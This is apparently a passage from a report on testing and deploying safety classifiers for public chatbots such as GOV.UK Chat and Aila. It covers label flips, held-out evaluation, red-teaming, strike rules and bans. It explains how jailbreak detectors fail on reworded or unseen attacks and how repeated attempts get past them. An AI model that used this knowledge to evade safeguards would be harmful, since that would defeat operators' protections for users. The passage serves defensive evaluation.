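Pinneri and Louizos also tried to reduce flips. Their remedy is a form of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as training a model to give similar outputs for related inputs without labelled examples of the right answer. It works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases a text and discards versions whose meaning has changed.
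2. The detector gives each remaining version a safety score pᵢ, and the software converts the scores to log-odds.
3. The software checks whether the converted scores are skewed, meaning that a few lie far to one side of the rest.
4. It sets one shared target, p̂, for all the versions. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which stays with the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.
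5. Training adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|, where n is the number of versions.

Suppose five versions of a text score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The detector would flag the first three and pass the other two. Two versions look much safer than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.15, and training pulls all five scores towards it. If training succeeds, the detector flags every version. Using the mean would have set the target at 0.39, much closer to the detector's threshold.

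The texts are unlabelled, so the method relies on the detector being right about most of the wordings. If it scores four versions of a harmful text as safe and recognises only the fifth, the target will be a "safe" score and training will teach it to miss the fifth as well. A detector can also become consistent by scoring every text as safe. Pinneri and Louizos saw signs of this when they used the average as the target: flip rates fell sharply, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy dropped. With the skew-based target, accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled responses, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the six detectors and hardly changed for the sixth.

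The table shows flip rates before and after this training. The average gives equal weight to the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups. The last two columns split the texts only by the detector's original verdict.

| Detector | Average of the three groups | Texts flagged as unsafe | Texts passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% → 24.66% | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% → 18.18% | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
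| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.87% → 9.14% | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.36% → 15.21% | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% → 15.65% | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% → 6.54% | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

The averages make the improvement look larger than it is, because they can fall even when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling alone, which only moves texts from one group to another, cut ShieldGemma 9B's average from 29.82% to 1.07%. The published averages for the trained 8B models also don't match the rates for their groups, which give averages of about 27.8% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for Granite Guardian.

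The results are more informative when split by verdict. All six detectors became more consistent on texts they flagged, but Llama Guard 3 8B still reversed its verdict on half of them. Five of the six became less consistent on texts they passed. Reversals on passed texts are still rare, but most of what a public service receives is legitimate, so a rise from 0.54% to 1.59% could affect more people than the improvement on flagged texts.

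Training had mixed results on unfamiliar styles. Pinneri and Louizos had the texts rewritten in four styles that were absent from training, including legal and mock-Shakespearean English. Training reduced flips on confidently unsafe texts for all six detectors, from 58.33% to 37.04% for Llama Guard 3 8B. On confidently safe texts, three detectors improved and three got worse. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on these texts rose from 18.90% to 26.85%, though it had been only 0.06% with ordinary paraphrases. Such a detector might flag an English teacher's request for help with a lesson on *Macbeth*, but the test again used model responses, not requests.

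Consistency training also requires access to the detector's parameters, so an operator that rents its detector cannot use it. An operator that trains its own can also try *HaloGuard*'s remedy for keyword shortcuts. This pairs each harmful prompt with a legitimate one on the same subject that shares as many of its words as possible. The pairs teach the detector to distinguish prompts that have similar wording but different purposes, whereas consistency training teaches it to recognise the same meaning in different words. The operator of a lesson planner, for example, could pair a request to make a weapon with a request for a lesson on the weapon's history. Unlike consistency training, this method needs someone to decide which requests are legitimate, but an operator with clear written rules has already made many of those decisions.

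## Testing a detector on prompts it has not seen

A public service receives attacks that did not exist when developers trained its detector, along with ordinary messages that look nothing like the training data. A test predicts how the detector will handle these only if the test prompts are unfamiliar in the same way. Many published tests use prompts similar to the training data. In GovTech's main test, for example, the same model wrote both the training and the test prompts.

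### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers usually pool several collections of prompts, shuffle them and set some aside for testing. In cross-validation, a common version of this, they divide the pool into parts, often five. They train the classifier on all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each test prompt is new to the classifier but comes from the same collections as the training prompts.

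*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared cross-validation with a stricter test. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In each round, Fomin trained a probe on the activations of an open-weight model using every dataset but one, then tested it on the one left out. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

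The table gives each probe's area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model behind the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen dataset | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
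| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) For Llama, the fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe ranked an attack below a harmless prompt in 88 of every 1,000 pairs instead of 4. Cross-validation also didn't predict which probe would do best on the unseen prompts. All four probes had nearly perfect cross-validation scores, and the Qwen probes scored slightly higher than the Llama probe there but much lower on the unseen prompts.

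For example, one of Fomin's datasets consists of ordinary business emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it included none. An operator who relied on the first figure would expect 8 false alarms in 1,000 such emails and get 174.

A detector needs testing on more than one unseen dataset, because results vary so much between them. When each collection was held out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although the two collections are similar and both widely used.

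### How a classifier recognises the dataset

The Enron emails are all harmless, so a classifier that learns to recognise their formatting can label them correctly without learning anything about attacks. The formatting is a dataset shortcut, a feature that shows where a prompt came from rather than what the user is requesting. In Fomin's collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, every example is an attack and contains the same system prompt with the same secret password. A classifier could label them all correctly by recognising the system prompt and ignoring the user's message.

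Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. To see how recognisable the datasets were, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama probe's activations, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed 14 features identified as shortcuts from a related classifier, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack from the training data. The probe caught 71.1% of harmful requests when Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, but only 44.6% with both held out. Some of the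 gap therefore comes from a lack of relevant examples, which an operator can reduce by adding more varied ones.

An operator can easily create a shortcut by accident. If all the attack examples come from public collections and all the legitimate messages come from the operator's own logs, the classifier can learn to recognize where a message came from rather than whether it is an attack. The operator can reduce this risk by putting both kinds of example into the service's own format, with the same system prompt, and by including harmless prompts from the public sources.

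### Comparing detectors at equal false alarm rates

A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of the harmful requests in Fomin's datasets. It also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts, so a service that relied on it would be nearly unusable. Detection rates are comparable only when the detectors have the same false alarm rate.

Fomin therefore ran three other detectors at their usual settings and adjusted the Llama probe's threshold to match each one's false alarm rate. The table shows the share of each kind of misuse that the detectors caught.

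| Detector | False alarm rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreak attempts | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B asked for a verdict | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

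Llama Guard was by far the best at catching harmful requests but poor at catching jailbreak attempts. When flags count as strikes against users, the false alarm rate matters at least as much as these differences in detection. If 2% of messages were jailbreak attempts like those in the test, about 71% of Prompt Guard's flags would be correct, compared with 16% of Llama Guard's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. Fomin could keep each dataset out of the probe's training, but the other detectors may have been trained on some of these public prompts. The probe benefited because Fomin set its threshold on the same harmless prompts used to measure its false alarm rate. Prompt Guard and two other specialised detectors scored 100% on password extraction, but all three may have reacted only to the system prompt that every example shares.

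One of those two was ProtectAI's detector, which caught 73.6% of jailbreak attempts but none of the harmful requests. That casts doubt on a result in *GuardNet* (2026), where the same company's detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of 0 on an unseen one. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorisation. But the unseen test, part of JailbreakBench, consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts, while ProtectAI trained its detector to find prompt attacks. The detector may have failed because it was not trained for that kind of prompt, rather than because the prompts were new.

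### Newly written prompts and later ones

An operator that buys a detector usually cannot retrain it with a particular dataset left out, but can test it on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable detectors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study.

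Qwen3Guard, the best detector on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A detector that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would be lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this with estimates calculated from Young's published totals.

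| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did perform worse on the unseen prompts. Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts in the two sets, since it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both.

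Young suggests that Granite Guardian may suit services that expect new attacks, because its accuracy fell least on new prompts. But it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. A detector that flagged messages at random would show no fall in accuracy, so operators should choose a detector by its results on new prompts rather than by how little its accuracy fell.

The new prompts were also harder than the public ones because their harmful aims were less explicit, so the falls reflect difficulty as well as novelty. Young acknowledges that the falls do not prove that the detectors had trained on the public prompts. Some of the labels are debatable. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a computing teacher might well ask a lesson planner.

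Splitting prompts by date avoids having to decide which ones count as new. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 harmless ones from real chatbot users, covering ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week, even on its own labels, greatly reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged one, and using human labels did no better. Retraining probably worked this well because the attacks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues made most of them by combining just 76 prompts, taken from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, with different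 harmful requests. They warn that a detector trained on its own labels cannot learn to recognise an entirely new kind of attack.

The researchers also found 54 jailbreaks among the prompts labeled harmless, by generating replies and examining the 1,200 prompts whose replies a moderation tool flagged. If they had kept those labels, a perfect detector would have appeared to raise false alarms on 0.27% of harmless prompts, nearly three times the limit they were testing. An operator that treats all its old messages as legitimate could reject a good detector because it found attacks that staff had missed.

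### What red-teaming can establish

Fixed test sets understate what attackers can do once they adapt to a defence, so Fomin recommends combining them with red-teaming. The operators of GOV.UK Chat and Aila have both done this, but they describe the results very differently.

Before its first public pilot of GOV.UK Chat, in November 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) said that its own testers had jailbroken the chatbot and that others might too. It later worked with the AI Security Institute and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence on further attacks. GDS reports that the institute's assessment and a separate IT security review found the chatbot resilient overall, but could not rule out a successful jailbreak.

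Oak National Academy says in its April 2025 safety policy that outside organisations red-teamed Aila before launch to ensure "jailbreaking was not possible". This may be loose wording for the aim. Clark and colleagues describe the aim more modestly, as ensuring that Aila aligned with HarmBench's standard evaluation framework. Neither document gives the number of attempts or successes.

Red-teaming can prove that a jailbreak is possible but cannot rule one out. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers may also try kinds of attack that the testers did not.

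Measuring how much effort an attack took is more useful than recording only whether it succeeded, because it can reveal progress even when every system is eventually broken. According to Computer Weekly, the AI Security Institute found a way around the protections of every system it tested. But over successive generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) rose from minutes to several hours.

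The result also depends on what the testers could access. Aila's system prompt is public, so a red team without it would be weaker than an attacker who had downloaded it.

### What the 508 attempts show

Pilot logs record how real people behave, which datasets and red teams cannot fully imitate. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped 508 jailbreak attempts across two pilots, which had 10,136 and 641 users. The team has not published how it counted the attempts.

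How the team counted attempts may have determined the result. If it counted only the questions that the input check rejected, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by definition, and the total left out any attack that got through. A successful jailbreak would be counted only if something else revealed it, such as the output check, a complaint or a member of staff reading the log.

In the web pilot, staff reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs out of 23,838 questions. Suppose ten jailbreaks had succeeded unnoticed. If the reviewed pairs were a random sample, there would be a 63% chance that they included none of the ten. Automated monitoring also flagged possible safety problems for human review, but such monitoring can miss the same attacks that the guardrails miss.

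The count could also be too high. If the input check wrongly failed 1% of legitimate questions, it would have produced about 260 false alarms over the two pilots, roughly half of the reported total. The count also doesn't measure how many people were responsible. If a few persistent users made most of the attempts, the team would learn less about the guardrails than it would from attempts by 508 different people.

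Even if the team had identified every attempt correctly, the result would apply to the whole service and not to its detector, because the output check may have stopped some attacks that the input check missed. To estimate the detector's bypass rate, the team would need to publish how many attempts each check stopped and the results of a search for attacks among the questions that passed.

### Replaying real usage

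An operator can also run a new detector on messages from its logs. This takes little effort and uses realistic data, but Oak's experience with its moderation agent shows that a replay can differ from live use.

Clark and colleagues had two sets of lessons for testing the agent. Aila had produced the first set, of more than 1,000 lessons, without input from teachers. These tended to be the most suitable version of each topic, because no user had steered them away from the curriculum. The second set was the 45,000 lessons that users had created since launch. Reviewing both sets revealed difficult cases, such as recent news that the model had not learned about and outdoor skills, which schools teach although they are not in the national curriculum.

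The agent often rated finished lessons differently than it had rated them live, when it might have seen only an alarming title. The researchers therefore split both sets into sections and checked them in the original order.

If the agent blocked a lesson at its title, the log contains no later sections, so nobody can tell whether the finished lesson would have been acceptable. This makes wrongly blocked lessons the hardest to study from logs, although they are the ones an operator most needs to find.

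When a detector uses earlier messages, testing it on a logged prompt requires exactly the messages that were available when the prompt was sent, and none that came later. "Make it more realistic" may be harmless after a request for a maths problem but worrying after a request about weapons. If the old detector blocked a message, testers also cannot tell from the log how the user would have continued had it been allowed.

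Oak's published evaluation covers the moderation agent. Clark and colleagues report no detection rate or false alarm rate for the input check, even though Oak blocks users whose messages the check repeatedly flags.

### A test protocol

The Government Digital Service's evaluation tool is a good model for the basic set-up. Its documentation, Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, describes tasks that each test one component of GOV.UK Chat by comparing its actual output with the expected output for a set of inputs. An operator could test an input detector in the same way, then check the results against live use:

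1. **Fix the version.** Record the definition of misuse, the detector's version and instructions, and what a flag will trigger. Test off-topic prompts, prompt attacks and harmful requests separately.
2. **Collect legitimate messages.** Aim for at least 3,000 from the service or a pilot, where privacy rules allow. Add difficult ones, such as requests for lessons on weapons or cyber security, and report them separately so that they do not distort the overall false alarm rate. Have two people check every message that the detector flags, because some will be real attacks.
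3. **Hold out whole sources of misuse.** Keep at least two public collections out of training, along with all attempts recorded after a chosen date and a few hundred prompts written by people who did not build the detector. Remove near-copies of training prompts. For a bought detector, treat only recent or newly written prompts as unseen, and keep them private.
4. **Set the threshold on other data.** Choose the highest false alarm rate that the service can accept, find the matching threshold on a separate set of legitimate messages, and do not change it after seeing the test results.
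5. **Report each source separately.** Give the bypass rate for every source and kind of misuse, including the worst, beside the false alarm rate. Include the uncertainty: if the detector misses 20 of 200 attacks, the true bypass rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. Add a few rewordings of each prompt to measure the label flip rate.
6. **Test the whole service.** Send the same prompts through every check and the main model. Record which component stopped each one and whether a harmful reply would have reached the user.
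7. **Bring in a red team.** Give the testers everything that an outsider could obtain, including any published prompts. Record their access, the hours they spent, the number of attempts and the time to the first success.
8. **Run the detector without blocking anyone.** For a few weeks, log its verdicts on live messages while the existing protections stay in place. Have staff read the flagged messages and a random sample of the rest, with the conversation as it stood at the time, and calculate the precision from their decisions.
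9. **Repeat the test.** Run it again after any change to the detector, the main model or the rules, and every few months even if nothing has changed. Once developers train on a test prompt, replace it with a new one.

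## Restricting users who are flagged repeatedly

Most detectors miss some attacks, and users can usually reword a blocked message and try again. A service that judges each message separately cannot detect that the same person has tried thirty times. Counting flags per user lets the service limit those attempts. But false alarms also add to the count, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable for blocking single messages can be far too high for banning users.

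### How much strikes hold back an attacker

Suppose each attempt gets past the detector with probability b, independently of the others, and the service bans the user after k blocks. The attacker fails completely only if the detector blocks the first k attempts in a row, which has probability (1 − b)^k. The chance of getting at least one attempt through before the ban is therefore

1 − (1 − b)^k

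The table gives this chance for several detectors. The last column shows what happens if the user makes 20 attempts and the service never bans anyone.

| Bypass rate | Ban after 1 block | Ban after 3 blocks | Ban after 5 blocks | 20 attempts, no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 99% |
| 46% | 46% | 84% | 95% | Over 99% |

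A strike rule does little unless the detector is already good. With a detector that misses 5% of attacks, a three-strike rule cuts the attacker's chance of getting at least one through from 64% to 14%. With one that misses 46%, roughly the rate of the programming tutor's layered filter, the chance is still 84%. If a user is banned after k strikes and the detector misses a fraction b of attacks, an attacker who continues until banned gets an average of kb / (1 − b) attacks through. Under the three-strike rule, that is 2.6 for the weaker detector and 0.16 for the stronger one.

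The main model may still refuse an attack that the detector misses. If it refuses nine in ten of these attacks, each attempt against the weaker detector has a 54% chance of earning a strike and a 4.6% chance of getting a harmful answer. The chance of getting one before the third strike falls from 84% to 22%. An operator with a mediocre detector may gain more from a model that refuses reliably than from a stricter strike rule.

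Real attempts are not independent, so strikes may be more or less effective than the formula predicts. They are more effective if a detector that catches one wording of a request also catches most of the others, and less effective if the attacker learns from each block. Maiorano's filter includes a session-level check for runs of blocked messages, but nobody has published a test of it.

### How often innocent users reach three strikes

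If a legitimate user sends n messages and the detector has a false alarm rate f, the chance of three or more false alarms is

1 − (1 − f)^n − nf(1 − f)^(n−1) − [n(n − 1)/2] f²(1 − f)^(n−2)

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no false alarms, exactly one and exactly two.

| False alarm rate | 20 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Under 0.01% | 0.015% | 8% |
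| 1% | 0.1% | 8% | 99.7% |
| 3.6% | 3% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

The 3.6% row shows Prompt Guard's false-positive rate in the tutoring benchmark. At that rate, a student who sent 100 honest questions would probably be flagged at least three times and lose their account under a three-strike rule.

If strikes never expire, false alarms do the most harm to the people who rely on the service most. A teacher who sends 100 messages a month sends about a thousand in a school year. At a 1% false alarm rate, about ten of those would be flagged by mistake, and nearly every regular user would eventually lose access. Occasional users would hardly be affected. In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, users asked about 2.5 questions each on average, so a typical user had little chance of collecting three flags.

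Letting strikes expire prevents many of the restrictions caused by false alarms. If each strike lapses after 20 messages, false alarms restrict a user only when three come close together. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of this is 0.1% in any single stretch of 20 messages. A longer history contains many overlapping stretches, so the chance rises to about 1.2% over 100 messages and about 12% over 1,000. Expiry barely weakens enforcement against someone who rewords one request over and over, since those strikes also come close together, but it gives more attempts to an attacker who spreads them over weeks.

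Even if each innocent user has only a small chance of being restricted, most restricted users can be innocent. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages, ten of the people are attackers, and all ten reach three strikes. At a 1% false alarm rate with no expiry, about 79 of the other 990 also reach three strikes, so nearly nine in ten restricted users are innocent. With the 20-message expiry, about 12 innocent users reach three strikes, still slightly more than the number of attackers.

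### Why the same people collect the false alarms

These calculations assume that false alarms are spread evenly across all users. In practice, false alarms fall on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, and those people face the same risk of being flagged every time they do it.

Shire and Kim's classifier flagged 31% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security. At that rate, a computing teacher who sent ten messages while preparing a cyber security unit would have a 64% chance of reaching three strikes. A colleague who sent as many messages, but on subjects where the detector flagged only 1%, would have a chance of about 0.01%. The detector's average false alarm rate could still be very low if few users were computing teachers. People who write in a language the detector handles badly face a similar risk on any subject.

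Retrying a blocked request makes a wrongful restriction more likely. A classifier gives the same message the same score each time, so a teacher who sends a blocked request twice more gets two more flags. If every innocent user did this, the chance of three strikes in 100 messages at a 1% false alarm rate would rise from 8% to 63%, the chance of at least one false alarm. The religious studies teacher in Clark and colleagues' example, whose title alone can trigger a block, might reach the limit within a minute.

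The simplest cases are users who resend the same message, which an operator can handle by counting identical messages once. Reworded requests are harder, because a teacher with an innocent lesson and an attacker with a harmful request both send several versions to get past the detector. The operator cannot tell them apart by the number of flags, but someone who reads the messages usually can.

Before enabling a strike rule, an operator can run it on old logs and count the accounts it would have restricted. Sorting those accounts by subject and language would show whether the rule mostly catches attackers or legitimate users, such as history teachers.

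### Rules at Mathspace, Aila, Rori and OpenAI

Few services publish their rules in enough detail to compare them with these numbers. Mathspace, an online maths platform for schools, is an exception.

Mathspace's *MiloAI just got safer* describes a system that rates the risk of every message a student sends to the company's AI tutor. Rude language and light insults are low risk and bring only a warning. Medium risk covers sexual content, requests for instructions that would help with violence or illegal harm, and other unsafe topics that pose no immediate danger to the student. The first medium-risk message blocks the chat for one hour, the second blocks it for 12 hours, and the third brings a permanent ban. The student's teacher receives an email with a link to the transcript and can have the ban lifted. The record resets after 30 days.

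Mathspace also separates off-topic use from misuse. If a chat drifts too far from the maths, the system ends it for that problem but does not ban the student. Its warnings come from a separate "Mathspace Robot" so that students don't start to see the tutor as a disciplinarian.

The policy's weakness is how it treats students who return after a successful appeal to the teacher. One more medium-risk message within 30 days gets them another permanent ban. If 1% of harmless messages were wrongly flagged as medium-risk, a student who sent 100 harmless messages in those 30 days would have a 63% chance of being banned again. Mathspace does not give a false alarm rate, and the true rate may be much lower than 1%, because students have little reason to mention weapons to a maths tutor.

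Some evidence for that comes from Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp used mainly by students from low-income families in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a feature that let students chat about learning from mistakes and practice before they began their maths. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students sent it 54,384 messages. A list of swear words and OpenAI's moderation model flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000. The team read the 27 conversations with flagged messages and judged that every flagged message deserved some correction. Even if all the flags had been false, at that rate a student who sent 100 messages would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged three or more times.

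Rori's response depended on the kind of message, not on how many had been flagged. For low-risk messages, the software removed the message from what the model would see next and asked the student to continue more appropriately. For high-risk messages, such as threats or signs of self-harm, it ended the conversation, told the student that a real person needed to look at the message, and emailed the team. Rori would not reply again until someone had looked at it. This happened once in the whole period, when the moderation model misclassified violent language as self-harm.

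Aila's rule is much less clear. Oak National Academy's safety policy says that repeated threats in what a user types will lead to a block or to restricted access to Oak's site, so a teacher could presumably lose access to more than the lesson planner. Toxic lessons can also lead to a block. The policy, the safety guide and the Oak National Academy FAQs do not say how many flags it takes or over what period Oak counts them, so a teacher who has had one lesson blocked cannot tell whether another attempt would put their access at risk. Staff review every logged incident, but the policy does not say whether they do so before a block takes effect.

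A service may want to keep private the number of strikes that leads to a restriction, since an attacker who knows the limit can stop just short of it. But it can still tell users about their own strikes without publishing the limit. For example, it can warn a user that "another message like this may pause your account", which gives an honest user a chance to change what they send before they are restricted.

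Operators can be restricted too. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 or later models repeatedly score as high risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access. In principle, a few users could therefore make a public service unavailable to everyone.

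To avoid that, OpenAI recommends that the operator attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then act against a single user, first by delaying replies while it runs extra checks. In high-confidence cases, it blocks the identifier completely and "cannot currently unblock" it. These measures are aimed mainly at dangerous biology and chemistry, so a lesson planner should rarely encounter them. Even so, an operator has reason to restrict its own users sensibly before OpenAI blocks them permanently.

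| Service | First response | After repeated flags | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathspace, medium risk | Warning and a 1-hour pause | 12-hour pause, then a permanent ban; reset after 30 days | Teacher can have the ban lifted |
| Aila | Block on the message or lesson | Block on the account; number and period unpublished | Oak staff review incidents |
| Rori in 2024, high risk | End of the conversation | No count described | Team reviews before the chat can resume |
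| OpenAI, for organisations | Error and warning email | Loss of access, usually after seven days | None described |

### Cutting off a user in distress

Mathspace treats clear signs of self-harm intent as high risk, along with credible threats to public safety. Its software ends the chat at once, shows a message encouraging the student to contact a trusted adult or a helpline, and bans the student until the teacher asks for the ban to be lifted. The company presents this response as care rather than judgement.

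The argument for stopping the conversation is that a maths tutor is not a counsellor, and a model that improvises may say something harmful or become a substitute for help. Levonian and Henkel argue that it is more ethical to end the chat and bring in a person than to have the model attempt a reply. But keeping the chat open does not guarantee that the user hears about better help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 17 chatbots responded when users with suicidal thoughts turned down a referral. Eight of them stopped making referrals after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never persisted, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly ten refusals on average.

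But cutting someone off can close the only channel they have chosen to use. A student who discloses something painful and immediately loses access may well conclude that they did wrong by disclosing it, and say nothing next time. Human help may also be hours away, particularly for students at home in the evening. Levonian and Henkel call their method "not ideal" and suggest starting a support session in the chat with a person, or connecting the student to contacts at their school.

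Repeating a fixed refusal is also a poor alternative. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, users escalated or stopped responding. It recommends pairing a safety warning with a follow-up that acknowledges what the person has said and offers a next step. This finding and the results on declined referrals suggest that a service should keep offering outside help but vary how it does so.

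In its *Generative AI* product safety standards, England's Department for Education expects tools that learners use to respond in tiers when they detect distress. Its two examples are pointing the learner to support pages and alerting the school's safeguarding lead, and neither involves a ban. The product should always direct the learner to human help.

It is probably better to restrict the model and leave the person's account alone. The service can stop generating free-form replies on the subject, keep the help message and contact details on screen, alert a named adult where there is one, and leave the rest of the product working. A student can then go back to fractions without waiting for a teacher to answer an email. A ban would be even harder to defend on a public service such as GOV.UK Chat, where there is no teacher to alert and nobody would follow up. A false alarm also does much less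 harm when the account stays open, because the student sees an unnecessary helpline number and carries on.

### Whether restrictions deter misuse

No published study appears to have measured whether strikes reduce misuse of an AI service. Companies publish how many accounts they ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for July to December 2025. This figure shows how much enforcement there is but not whether it works, since the total would rise if the same people kept returning and being banned again.

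The best available evidence on warnings comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments by adults in the United States. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted those above a higher threshold and warned the users who had posted them. Comments just above and just below the higher threshold are much alike, so comparing what their users did next comes close to a randomised trial.

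Users whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had, on average, 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion with a warning reduced this by 0.12, or about half. Warned users also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13, so much of the early improvement came from people commenting less. After four weeks, the warning no longer had a clear effect on how much they commented, but they were still breaking the rules less often.

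Facebook also suspended commenters for 24 hours if they had recently broken the rules. Over four weeks, deletion reduced their later violations by 0.28, compared with 0.19 for people who received only a warning. The margins of error overlap widely and the two groups already differed, so this does not show that suspension reduced violations further. Hiding comments had no measurable effect on commenters' behaviour. This may be because people have to be told before they change, although Facebook hid comments at a lower threshold than it deleted them.

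Wikipedia offers evidence on how long a restriction should last. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or repeatedly undoing other people's edits. Within six months, moderators had blocked 38.5% of them again, and 30% had left. Editors blocked for more than a day were no less likely to reoffend than those with shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30%, compared with 24%).

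Moderators probably gave longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide some deterrent effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that longer blocks deter users more.

Perceived fairness seemed to matter more. Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, while those who directly challenged the block were more likely to. Editors were also less likely to reoffend if a moderator shortened their block, even though the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that granting an appeal makes the system seem reasonable. But moderators tend to be lenient with people who admit fault, and those people might have behaved better anyway.

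These findings apply only partly to chatbots. The Facebook result covers comments that were borderline cases for deletion, whose authors are more like careless users than determined attackers. The study also counted a comment as a violation only if Facebook hid or deleted it, so an author who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would have appeared to stop making them. Persistent attackers on an AI service try to evade detection in the same way, so a fall in flags after a warning could mean that the user stopped or that the user learned to avoid being flagged.

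The penalties also differ between services. A suspended Facebook user loses an audience, and a blocked Wikipedia editor may lose standing among colleagues, but someone who misuses a lesson planner in private loses only a free account. According to the research reviewed in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), bans drive many users away from social platforms, while a few evade them. A warning will probably stop many curious or careless users of an AI service but do little to deter someone with a serious aim.

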